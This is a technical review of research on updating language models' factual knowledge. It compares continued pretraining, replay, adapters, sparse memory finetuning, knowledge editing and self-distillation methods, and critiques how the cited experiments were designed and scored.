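Switching to a better pretrained model may help more than any of these methods. Agarwal and Nenkova's oldest system, which used GloVe, a fixed list of word representations, scored 54.1 at finding names in 2019 tweets after training on labels from 2014. New labels raised this to 63.0, but RoBERTa scored 77.8 with the old labels. In classifying articles by subject, either new labels or the switch to RoBERTa raised the score from about 68 to 78. RoBERTa had a better design and far more pretraining text, some of it from as late as 2019, so the comparison doesn't show how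 much of the gain came from newer text.

### When the answer has to come from memory

These tasks require little recall of facts, because the input contains most of the evidence for the answer, such as the complaints in a review or, when sorting tweets by party, the wording of the tweet. The results therefore don't show that updating a model's facts is useless.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a task where the input contains no such evidence. They wrote 438 questions asking who held a certain government post in a certain country in 2019. They then pretrained versions of a 287-million-parameter model on news articles, with cutoffs at the end of each year from 2012 to 2019. They fine-tuned every version on the same kind of question about 2011, so only the pretraining differed. Accuracy on the 2019 questions was substantially lower for versions whose pretraining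 data ended earlier. The later versions were also trained on more text in total, but adding more text from before 2013 could not have supplied the names of people who took office in 2018.

The pretraining date made no difference when the researchers gave the models an article containing the answer. They tested two models on 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009. One was pretrained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other on news up to the end of 2009, and both had an F1 of 0.47. The pretraining dates were only a year apart, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the questions about officials.

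Another of their experiments suggests why tasks with long inputs suffer less. They trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested how well it predicted articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity was 22 over all words but 110 on words that had become much more common since its training, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article, and 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context. The model could copy a new name once it had appeared in the article, and a passage given with a question supplies names in the same way.

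Lazaridou and colleagues also kept training the model on the new articles as they arrived. This lowered perplexity by 40% on the newly common words but by only about 1% overall. As on Reddit, new text helped mainly with a small number of words. Whether a task improves depends on whether its answers rely on those words.

### Current models

Luu and colleagues crossed old and new text with old and new labels, and nobody seems to have repeated that full comparison on current models. The closest work, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), tested the two remedies separately.

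For labels, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model from 2024, to read descriptions of software vulnerabilities and name the type of programming weakness behind each one. They compared labels from the latest year with the same number of labels drawn from all earlier years. The latest labels gave higher average accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities in all 20 combinations of test year and number of labels, with an average gain of 2.63 points.

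For text, they continued pretraining small models on medical or scientific papers from different years. Papers from the current year always worked better than papers from five years earlier. But the goal here was to predict the next year's text, and BERT's results on Reddit had shown that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at a task. So we can't tell from these experiments which remedy would help more with the vulnerabilities.

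Many developers now describe a task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning a model for it. There are then no task labels to go out of date, and a prompted model would not have learned the party balance of 2015 from a task's training set. Its performance can still vary with the date of the input. Thomas and colleagues prompted two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, without web access. Both versions did better on later articles when answering questions about news from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later passages when identifying which paper a passage cited.

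As with Daily Oracle, the decline may only mean that the later questions were harder. In the citation task, for example, the model chooses among all the works that a paper cites, so the task gets harder if reference lists grow longer.

*Test of Time* (2025) comes closer to separating recall from reasoning in prompted models by comparing two kinds of question based on the same scientific papers. Leading models did no worse on papers published after their cutoffs when a language model had written multi-step questions about them, but most did visibly worse on fill-in questions taken directly from the papers' text. The study was about whether models had already seen test material, so the drop may reflect memory of exact sentences more than knowledge of facts. Either way, the pretraining date made a visible difference only when models could draw on memory.

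In some tasks, the right label is a fact that can change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes an evaluation of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. The models did much worse on questions that needed the latest verdict and often gave an outdated one. Further pretraining on recent text is more likely to help here than with the party classifier, because a new medical review states its verdict, while a tweet rarely names its author's party. But older medical publications greatly outnumber the new reviews, so further pretraining would have to overcome the same imbalance as in the case of Adler and Brandt.

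## Which ways of further pretraining add facts and lose the fewest?

In the largest experiments so far, mixing old text into the new and lowering the learning rate protected most of what a model knew. In smaller experiments, freezing part of the model and adding new parameters worked best, and replaying old text gave mixed results. The replay results varied partly because researchers used different learning rates and replayed different old text, and partly because of how they scored the models.

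### Six methods on one benchmark

Jang and colleagues compared six methods on their 2021 benchmark. They used T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

Plain continued pretraining trains the model to fill in hidden names and dates in the news articles. It adjusts all 737 million parameters to make the right words more probable and does nothing to protect old facts.

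RecAdam, a form of regularization, also pulls each parameter back toward its pretrained value. Training minimizes

λ × (loss on the new text) + (1 − λ) × (γ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ⁰ is its pretrained value and γ sets the strength of the pull. The weight λ rises from about 0 to about 1 during training, so the pull fades. It is equally strong for every parameter, so the developer needs neither the old text nor an estimate of which parameters matter.

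Mix-Review replays a shrinking share of old text, which Jang and colleagues sampled from English Wikipedia.

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two very thin matrices, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it contains about a million numbers, while B and A together contain 8,192 at the size Jang and colleagues chose.

K-Adapter adds two or three new layers to the model, each built like its existing layers. The sixth method adds a second, smaller encoder. Both encoders receive the same sentence, and the decoder uses their combined output. The version of T5 that learned to answer "Lagarde" used this sixth method.

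With LoRA, K-Adapter and the added encoder, the researchers froze T5's original encoder but kept training its decoder, because that worked better than freezing both. More than 400 million parameters therefore still changed. The table gives the percentage of sentences each version completed correctly. FUAR is the number of points lost on old facts divided by the number gained on the other facts, so lower is better.

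| Method | Time-invariant facts | Updated facts | New facts | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 | – |
| Plain continued pretraining | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 1.08 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 0.84 |
| Mix-Review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter, two layers | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 0.33 |
| K-Adapter, three layers | 19.76 | 12.66 | 4.02 | 0.33 |
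| Added encoder | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 0.28 |

The added encoder cut the loss of old facts from 11.3 points to 3.9, and the model learned more than it did with plain training. The four versions with added parameters are too close on recent facts to rank. Their scores differ by at most four sentences on updated facts and eight on new facts.

Jang and colleagues credit the added parameters for keeping old facts, but freezing the encoder may explain much of the effect. LoRA added only about a million parameters but still kept 3.7 points more of the old facts than plain training. A run with a frozen encoder and no added parameters would have separated the two effects.

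RecAdam barely protected old facts, probably because its pull toward the original weights faded too soon. The researchers set the midpoint of the fade somewhere in the first 1,000 of about 25,000 steps, so the model spent most of its training without any protection.

### Repeated text, repeated rounds and learning rate

Jang and colleagues also trained T5 on a random tenth of the articles, with eight passes instead of four. Plain training took a fifth as many steps as before but left T5 with slightly fewer old facts (11.86%). Eight passes over the earlier half of that sample left it with 9.68%. They conclude that training repeatedly on the same text is a critical cause of forgetting.

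Repetition can't explain the drop from 11.86% to 9.68%, because both runs made eight passes. The smaller set of articles covered fewer subjects, and training on a narrow range of text may itself do damage. The pattern also didn't hold for K-Adapter with two layers, which scored 19.59% in the main experiment, 18.16% on the tenth and 19.11% on half of that tenth.

Training on the two halves in turn instead of together, for the same total number of steps, lowered the score on old facts from 11.86% to 9.40% with plain training and from 18.16% to 15.78% with K-Adapter. The second round also erased some of what the model had learned in the first. With plain training, T5's score on sentences from the first half-year rose from 8.69% to 20.60% after the first round, then fell to 14.37% after the second. The researchers suspect the learning rate, which was reset to its starting value at the beginning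 of each round.

Lowering the learning rate gives plain training much of the benefit of adapters. K-Adapter at a rate of 0.0001 scored 19.9% on old facts and 14.9% on recent ones, each less than 1.5 points higher than plain training at 0.00001. At 0.001, the rate in the main experiment, K-Adapter scored 5.3 points higher than plain training on old facts. So some of the gap in the table above comes from a high learning rate that hurt plain training most.

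### Only the changes, or all of Wikipedia?

For *TemporalWiki*, Jang and colleagues updated GPT-2 every month from September to December 2021. They trained one version on each month's full Wikipedia and the others on only the new and changed text, some with protection for old facts and some without.

The table averages their monthly results. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Method | Hours per update | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
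|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 363 | 413 |
| Whole of Wikipedia | 24 | 372 | 404 |
| Changes only, plain | 2.5 | 419 | 338 |
| Changes only, RecAdam | 4 | 393 | 314 |
| Changes only, replay | 6 | 355 | 337 |
| Changes only, LoRA | 2 | 372 | 376 |
| Changes only, K-Adapter | 2 | 331 | 336 |

Training on the whole encyclopedia taught the model little about the changes, although the same altered sentences appeared just as often. Those sentences were less than a tenth of the text, and the rest presumably reinforced what the model had already learned. Plain training on the changes alone taught the model far more about them but did the most damage to unchanged facts.

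K-Adapter had the best balance between adding new facts and keeping old ones. Its update took two hours, compared with 24 for a full pass, and the paper bases its claim of a twelvefold saving in computation on that difference. The saving was smaller with replay, where an update took a quarter as long as a full pass.

K-Adapter also seemed to improve the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, which is odd because the training text consisted of changes. It probably improved the model's handling of the test's unnatural wording instead. After brief tuning on 500 facts in the same form, the improvement disappeared, with an average perplexity on unchanged facts of 115 for K-Adapter and 112 for the model without any update.

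### Why did replay do badly on T5 and well on GPT-2?

Mix-Review had the worst ratio of any method on T5, but it was among the best methods in *TemporalWiki*. In the 2021 experiments on GPT-2, it was the only method that raised the score on old facts.

Replay protected old facts better than plain training in all three experiments. The benefit on T5 was only one point in the main run but more than six in the run on half a year of articles. The experiments differ mainly in how much replay slows the learning of recent facts.

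Part of that disagreement comes from how the methods are scored. On GPT-2, Jang and colleagues reported a FUAR of zero for replay, even though replay raised the score on recent facts only from 4.3% to 5.57%, the smallest gain of any method.

*TemporalWiki* reports a similar result, though it doesn't show up in the perplexities. After the brief tuning, Jang and colleagues also measured how many words of the right answer the models produced. On changed facts, the average F1 over the four months was 3.0 without any update, 3.2 with replay and 4.0 with plain training on the changes. This measure is the closest to the one used on T5, and replay again taught the model the least among the methods that trained only on changes. All the scores are very low, and the researchers warn that results after tuning depend heavily on the 500 examples, so this is only weak evidence.

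The choice of old text probably matters too. In *TemporalWiki*, the new and replayed text both came from Wikipedia, and the replayed text was the August 2021 edition. Most of it was still true, and it covered the same kinds of fact as the test. With T5, the new text was news and the replayed text was Wikipedia, so the two differed more, and more of the training went to other subjects.

Learning rate has the clearest effect. The successful GPT-2 runs used a rate of 0.0001, a tenth of T5's. When Jang and colleagues trained GPT-2 at T5's rate, replay no longer prevented forgetting. The score on old facts fell from 38.1% to 32.1%, and on recent facts from 4.4% to 1.6%. Plain training scored even lower on old facts, at 23.0%.

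Brief tuning before the test may have helped replay in the 2021 experiment on GPT-2, as Jang and colleagues suspect. But it can't explain the perplexities in the *TemporalWiki* table, which the researchers measured without any tuning.

Model type is the hardest cause to judge, because T5 and GPT-2 were never trained on the same text at the same rate and given the same test. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since Wu, Shi and colleagues found that replay did not harm a smaller T5.

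### Ten years of web pages

Replay has done better in larger experiments. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and Gupta (2024) combined it with a change to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves a model slow to learn anything more. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate again when new data arrived, then gradually lowered it, mixing in old text throughout.

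With this recipe, a model with 405 million parameters matched one retrained from scratch on all the data, whether the new data were another English collection or German text. A model with 10 billion parameters did the same with the English data. Ibrahim and colleagues judged this by final loss and average scores on standard tests. Neither measures whether a model has replaced an outdated fact, and the old and new data differed in source or language rather than in date.

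*TiC-LM* trained models of one and three billion parameters on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. A large part of each model's training used the first month's crawl, and the rest was split equally among the later months. For comparison, the paper also retrained a model from scratch at seven points about two years apart.

The best combination used half of each month's training for new text, spread the other half evenly over all earlier months, and lowered the peak learning rate from one month to the next. It nearly matched the retrained series on old web pages and did better on pages from the current month. It trained on 440 billion tokens instead of 1.16 trillion, which the paper reports as 2.6 times less computation.

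The saving applies to a developer who needs an up-to-date model throughout the decade. One who wanted only a July 2024 model could have trained the last of the seven from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run used.

Without replay, perplexity on earlier months' pages was about 8.5% higher than for that last retrained model. With replay and the falling learning rate, it was about the same as the retrained model's. Penalties that kept the model close to its earlier state helped less. A penalty on changing important parameters left a gap of nearly 6%, and a penalty on changing the model's outputs had no effect.

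Too much replay also made the model learn recent pages poorly. When every month seen so far got an equal share, the newest month's share fell to less than 1% by the end.

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay improved results on mathematics questions, where old pages are still useful, but worsened them on Stack Overflow, a programming question site, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a code library first released in 2016. Much of the replayed text was written before PyTorch existed.

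Replay made little difference for facts in Wikipedia. On unchanged facts from earlier months, perplexity was 2.6% above the reference with ordinary training, 1.0% with the falling learning rate alone, and 0.7% when replay was added. Even without replay, the models sometimes did best on a month's facts years after training on that month's crawl, evidently because later crawls contained the same facts.

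### When the new text already contains the old

That repetition is central to the experiment by Öncel and colleagues, published in September 2026. They used two OLMo2 models, three Llama models and Gemma-3-1B. Gemma's knowledge cutoff was August 2024, and the others' was December 2023. The training text was educational pages selected from later crawls, up to mid-2025.

The table shows how many F1 points each model gained or lost on questions drawn from daily news. It orders the models by how much pretraining they had received relative to their size.

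| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +6 | +9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | 0 | +2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +4 | +7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +5 | +5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +2 | +4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −1 | −1 |

Öncel and colleagues count five of the six models as improving on both kinds of question. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, had a change that rounds to zero for events before the cutoff, so it is safer to say that four models improved on those events and one stayed level. On the same events, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B improved only at true-or-false questions and got slightly worse at multiple-choice ones.

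The researchers suggest that a model with less pretraining for its size has more room to learn. The results fit that idea except for Llama-3.1-8B, but with six models the relationship could easily be chance.

Öncel and colleagues credit the overlap between web crawls for the survival of older facts. The data-preparation program removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a model that trains on the 2025 crawl may reread an old article about Dante along with the latest news. With this kind of replay, the developer doesn't have to store old text or choose how much to use, and updated pages reappear in their new form.

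The explanation is plausible and fits the results of *TiC-LM*, but Öncel and colleagues didn't test it directly. A direct test would train one model on a full crawl and another only on pages that no earlier crawl contained. This is possible for two of the six models because OLMo2's developers published their pretraining data, though Öncel and colleagues argue that nobody can build such a collection, since most developers keep their data secret. Educational pages may also restate old facts more clearly than typical web text, which would raise scores on older questions without any overlap.

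Overlap may also explain why repeated updates did less harm here than on T5. The researchers updated Llama-3.2-3B on text from three half-year periods, one period at a time. Its F1 on events before the cutoff was 53.6 at the start, then 55.2, 55.0 and 53.5 after the three rounds. On events from early 2025, its final F1 was 58.9, compared with 59.1 for a model trained on all the text at once. The small drop in the third round is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same training, so ruling out a slow decline would take many more rounds.

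Repeated passes did little harm either. Gemma-3-1B scored almost the same after about seven passes over six billion tokens as after one. Jang and colleagues had attributed much of the forgetting in T5 to repetition, but they trained it on a collection hundreds of times smaller. Training on a collection seven times larger but of lower quality gave Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B no further gain, and OLMo2-1B gained only two points.

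### What the averages hide

For each run, Öncel and colleagues counted the questions that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. They collected 191 such pairs of figures across models, learning rates, training texts and sizes of LoRA. The line that best fits them is

answers lost = 0.60 × answers gained + 2.5,

with both as percentages of all the questions. A run that gained 20% would lose 14.5%, for a net improvement of 5.5 points. A run that gained less than about 6% would be expected to lose more than it gained. In practice, 82% of the configurations came out ahead.

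No configuration added many facts while losing almost none. The LoRA runs showed the same trade-off as the others, even though LoRA freezes the original parameters. At a large enough size, LoRA matched full training on both old and new events. It used less memory than full training but was no faster.

Lucky guesses raise the counts of both lost and gained facts, so they account for some of this pattern. The true number of facts lost per fact gained may be lower than 0.6, and questions with free-form answers would give a better estimate.

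On average, the models kept their general ability, but both OLMo2 models lost six or seven points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. They were also among the models that learned most from the news.

### One learning rate for facts, another for general ability?

Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B at a range of learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Its score on the news questions was highest at 0.00003 and fell back to about its starting level at the highest rate. Its average on the tests of general ability kept rising with the learning rate, from 46% before training to 52% at the highest rate. They conclude that the best rate for general ability is about ten times the best rate for facts.

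The evidence for the higher rate is poor. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 38% to 62%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Accuracy on a set of science questions doubled from 43% to 86%, which may also reflect the form of the answers more than ability. Accuracy fell from 55% to 47% in arithmetic and from 54% to 49% in choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

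The best learning rate for facts also varied between models. Öncel and colleagues recommend about 0.00003, but OLMo2-1B did slightly worse on the news questions after training near that rate than before any update. After training at 0.000001, it improved by five points. A developer would have to test several rates on recent questions for each model, as the researchers advise.

### Changing only the parameters a fact needs

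All the methods so far adjust the same parameters for every new text, even when they freeze the rest. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each update to a few parameters that other facts rarely use.

They built a model of 1.3 billion parameters in which one layer is a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up the slots that best match the input, 32 for each of four separate lookups, and adds what they contain to its calculation. When a new fact arrives, the training program counts which slots the model used and gives each slot a score:

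(share of this batch's lookups) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)],

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text and b is the number of those in which the model used the slot. Search engines rank words in a document in much the same way. With a sample of 1,000 batches, a slot that the model used in every one scores zero, however often the new fact needs it, because it probably helps with grammar or other general work. A slot with 1% of the lookups that appeared in only nine of the 1,000 scores 0.046. The program then trains only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment, and freezes everything else.

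Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in several wordings, then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate collection of factual questions. Its F1 fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the parameters, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse training, although the model learned the new facts about equally well with all three. It forgot more when they trained every memory slot it had looked up, so the choice of slots matters as well as the memory layer. Sparse training also worked better than the alternatives on paragraphs from Wikipedia.

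The setting was much harsher than an ordinary update because each batch contained only rewordings of a single fact, which encourages forgetting, and none of the methods replayed old text. Sparse training used a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) from the other methods, but Lin and colleagues report that it still forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

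The experiment doesn't show whether the method can replace an outdated fact, because it used trivia whose answers don't change, such as the name of the cat in a British television comedy and the length of a swimmer's ban. Learning that Lagarde had succeeded Draghi would require weakening the old answer as well as adding the new one, and the old answer might be spread over slots the program had left frozen.

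This method requires a model with memory layers, which few developers have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding these layers to pretrained models and also reports rapid learning with little forgetting.

### Editing facts one at a time

Editing goes further and changes the parameters for a fact specified in advance. Wang and colleagues describe two main approaches. In one, a second network learns to predict parameter changes that produce the new answer without affecting unrelated ones. In the other, researchers first find where the model recalls the fact. ROME, one such method, traces recall to the model's middle layers, then calculates a change to one weight matrix that produces the new answer and disturbs the rest as little as possible. MEMIT extends the calculation to several layers and can change thousands of facts at once.

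An edited model can answer the edited question correctly and still get related questions wrong. A model that has learned "The head of the European Central Bank is Lagarde" may fail to identify which institution Lagarde heads, and some methods try to correct for this. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments in which edits to a concept's definition were reliable but had little effect on the model's answers about specific examples of the concept.

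Many edits in succession are riskier than one. Each edit is calculated to preserve the model as it stands, including any damage from earlier edits, and it changes matrices that also hold other facts. Small side effects can therefore build up even if every edit passes its own test. A single month of Wikidata also holds far more candidate changes than the thousands that MEMIT can handle together. Editing makes more sense for a short list of important corrections, such as the new head of a central bank, between rounds of further pretraining.

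## Do methods that preserve tasks also keep facts right?

Several recent methods train a model on its own answers, and they preserve its older skills better than ordinary fine-tuning does. These methods can also add new facts, but it is much less clear whether they can replace outdated ones, because the main experiment on that question has serious flaws.

### Learning from its own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers from an outside source, whereas in on-policy training the model writes its own. The training program then adjusts the model according to how good those answers are. The best-known form is reinforcement learning. GRPO, a popular version, has the model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

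Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Because forgetting depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As the GRPO versions improved at the new skill, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The fine-tuned versions matched them on the new skill only by getting worse on the benchmarks, most sharply after training on mathematics.

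Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained with GRPO learns from its own answers, and from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference reduced forgetting, the researchers tried two more methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Training on right and wrong answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. So the protection came from using the model's own answers.

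### The nearest right answer

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves a model's answers. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q over the same answers is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

It is zero when the two sets are identical.

They studied it in a small image network that had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose the network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 40%, "8" 20% and the odd digits 40%. Rewarding every even answer removes the odd ones and keeps the proportions of the rest, so "4" rises to 67% and "8" to 33%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Fine-tuning on the label "8", which is equally correct, would push "8" towards 100% and the divergence towards ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

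In this network, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task, recognizing clothes. In the language models, it explained 71%. Measures of how much the parameters had changed explained 58% at most. The researchers also fine-tuned the network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing answers, and it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore get the same protection from ordinary fine-tuning by choosing the right training answers. Researchers still don't know why a shift on the new task should damage old ones.

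Skills benefit because a problem usually has many good solutions, and the model already tends to use some of them. An outdated fact usually has only one right replacement. If a model gives "Lagarde" a probability of 1%, a model that always answers "Lagarde" has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from it, and no model that always answers correctly is closer. Reinforcement learning may not even find the answer, since eight attempts would include "Lagarde" only about 8% of the time and GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally wrong answers. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), GRPO improved factual recall more than three other methods did, but it struggled where the model rarely produced the right answer to begin with.

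### A teacher that has seen the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word, so it doesn't need scores. In self-distillation, according to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher is the student model itself, an earlier version of it, or the same model given a different input.

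*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The student model sees only the question, while the teacher, a smoothed copy of the same model, also sees a worked example of a good answer. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is nearly the same model, its answers stay close to what the student would have written. On the tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a fine-tuned model.

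The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on three skills separately. Before this training, the model averaged 65.5 on the six benchmarks from the 2025 experiments.

| Skill | New skill, before | New skill, fine-tuning | New skill, SDFT | Benchmarks, fine-tuning | Benchmarks, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
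| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

More than half of the loss after fine-tuning on chemistry came from one instruction-following test, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3. MMLU, the benchmark closest to a test of factual knowledge, fell from 71.7 to 64.6 with fine-tuning and to 70.7 with SDFT. So a method that protects skills can also protect facts that nobody is trying to change.

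When the researchers trained one model on all three skills in turn, SDFT kept the earlier skills and fine-tuning did not. But SDFT took about four times as long to train, and on a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than fine-tuning, presumably because a model that small makes poor use of the worked example.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SDFT on new facts, using Wikipedia articles about nine natural disasters of 2025, such as the Myanmar earthquake. Here the teacher saw the article and the right answer. SDFT got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% for continued pretraining on the articles. A model that always received the right article scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning on questions and answers scored 80%.

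This is good evidence that SDFT can add facts. But the model had no earlier answers about these disasters, so it had nothing to unlearn. The reported results for this test also don't show what happened to the model's older facts.

### Eight methods on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares skills and facts more directly. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B, using the same training stages for each, with the model's written reasoning turned off.

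Two methods change only the prompt. GEPA rewrites the instructions and keeps whichever version scores best, while ACE adds and drops entries in a list of written tips. Four methods change all the parameters: ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO, an adapted SDFT, and one that the paper calls SDPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last two methods compress information. Cartridges freezes the model and trains a small block of stored activations that the model reads before every input. In-place TTT makes small changes to the parameters while the model reads an input, then discards those changes.

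The domain setting is the sequence of tool use, finance and biology. In the facts setting, the model went through three rounds of changes between copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In the share-price setting, it trained on company reports one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. (A fourth setting, with tasks in web applications, covered only ACE and fine-tuning.)

The scores for facts are the share of answers that overlapped enough with the right one.

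| Method | New domains | Changed and unchanged facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Learned finance fast, then lost it | Best on changed facts, reaching 0.24; unchanged fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on later years |
| ACE | Similar, slightly steadier | Same pattern, but weaker | Improved on past years, failed on later ones |
| Fine-tuning | Ended below its start on at least one task | Best gain on changed facts smaller than GRPO's | Near chance |
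| Adapted SDFT | Ended at or above its start on all three | Struggled with changed facts; unchanged fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | About 0.50 on past years, up to 0.62 on later ones |
| GRPO | Ended below its start on at least one task | Changed facts 1.6 points above the start on average | Got worse on past and later years |
| "SDPO" | Ended above its start on finance and biology | Like SDFT, but with a smaller fall | Held up on later years |
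| Cartridges | Flat or falling | Changed facts 0.8 points below the start on average | 0.55 to 0.58 throughout |
| In-place TTT | Flat or falling | Little change | 0.47 on average |

On these figures, the best method for accumulating skills did the most obvious damage to the model's factual knowledge. Among the methods that change parameters, GRPO did best on facts but failed on share prices, where a sound reading of a report often earns no reward because the price moved for other reasons. The methods that rewrite prompts improved most on changed facts but got worse on unchanged ones.

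The paper's explanation is that SDFT keeps the model close to its earlier version. This helps the model accumulate skills or weak signals over time, but it makes old answers harder to change.

The differences behind this pattern are small. Each round used 50 questions about changed facts and 50 about unchanged ones, with eight answers to each. GRPO's average gain of 1.6 points equals less than one question, and its largest gain in any round, 6.2 points, equals about three. The 0.62 for share prices is also uncertain, because after training on 2019 the only later reports left were 50 from 2020. Random guessing would get 31 or more of those right about 6% of the time, and testing eight methods made it more likely that at least one would score that well by chance.

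### Could the model have learned the tested facts?

In each round, the researchers list 500 changed facts for training and another 50 for testing, and they don't say that the two sets overlap. If the sets are separate, fine-tuning on the 500 could not have taught the model the other 50. Learning who runs the European Central Bank, for example, wouldn't tell it who manages Chelsea. The scores on changed facts would then mostly measure whether training had helped the model to guess, or to answer in short phrases like those in the answer key. That would also explain how GRPO could improve the scores, since it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces.

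The methods didn't receive the same information either. Those that change all the parameters were trained on question-and-answer pairs. Cartridges and In-place TTT used whole Wikipedia articles. Judging by the number of articles, about 528 a round, these probably included the subjects of the 50 changed facts. For Cartridges, the first batch also deliberately included articles about the subjects of the *unchanged* test facts, so its steady score on those facts is weak evidence about forgetting. According to the paper, GEPA chose its prompts by their scores on the validation set, which contained changed facts but no unchanged ones. If these were also the test questions, GEPA's lead on changed facts came partly from choosing prompts that had already scored well on them.

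The training was also very light. In each round, the parameter-changing methods used a single pass through the 500 examples, or about 16 updates. Shenfeld and colleagues typically used four passes when they trained a model on the disasters with SDFT.

### SDFT and SDPO under changed definitions

The July comparison changed SDFT's teacher. In the original, the teacher is a running average of the student, so it improves as the student learns. In the comparison, the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage. The researchers call this their only modification, which suggests that the teacher still saw a worked example.

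The paper's explanation depends on this change. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original SDFT as a "maximum-plasticity choice", because the student's target is the teacher's output after seeing the example, and nothing pulls the student back toward its old answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a frozen teacher, which was stable but consistently did worse than the running-average teacher. The July results for SDFT therefore come from a more conservative version of the method.

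It is unclear what SDPO stands for in the comparison. The comparison describes it as "sequential DPO", after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the paper it cites, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), uses SDPO for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which has no such pairs. There, the model attempts a problem and then receives feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The same model reassesses every word of the original attempt with the feedback in its prompt, and the model without the feedback is trained on the differences between the two assessments.

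If the comparison's description is accurate, its results are not evidence about the method of Hübotter and colleagues. Their own results fit the pattern for skills. On programming problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9 to 48.8 with their method and to 41.2 with GRPO. Its average on four other measures fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with their method and to 41.8 with GRPO, so neither caused much forgetting. They didn't test changed facts.

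### Does an anchor resist revision?

Training that keeps a model close to its earlier version should slow its learning of changed facts but preserve unchanged ones, because the earlier version still answers those as well as it ever did. The reported fall from 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts is the opposite of what such training should do.

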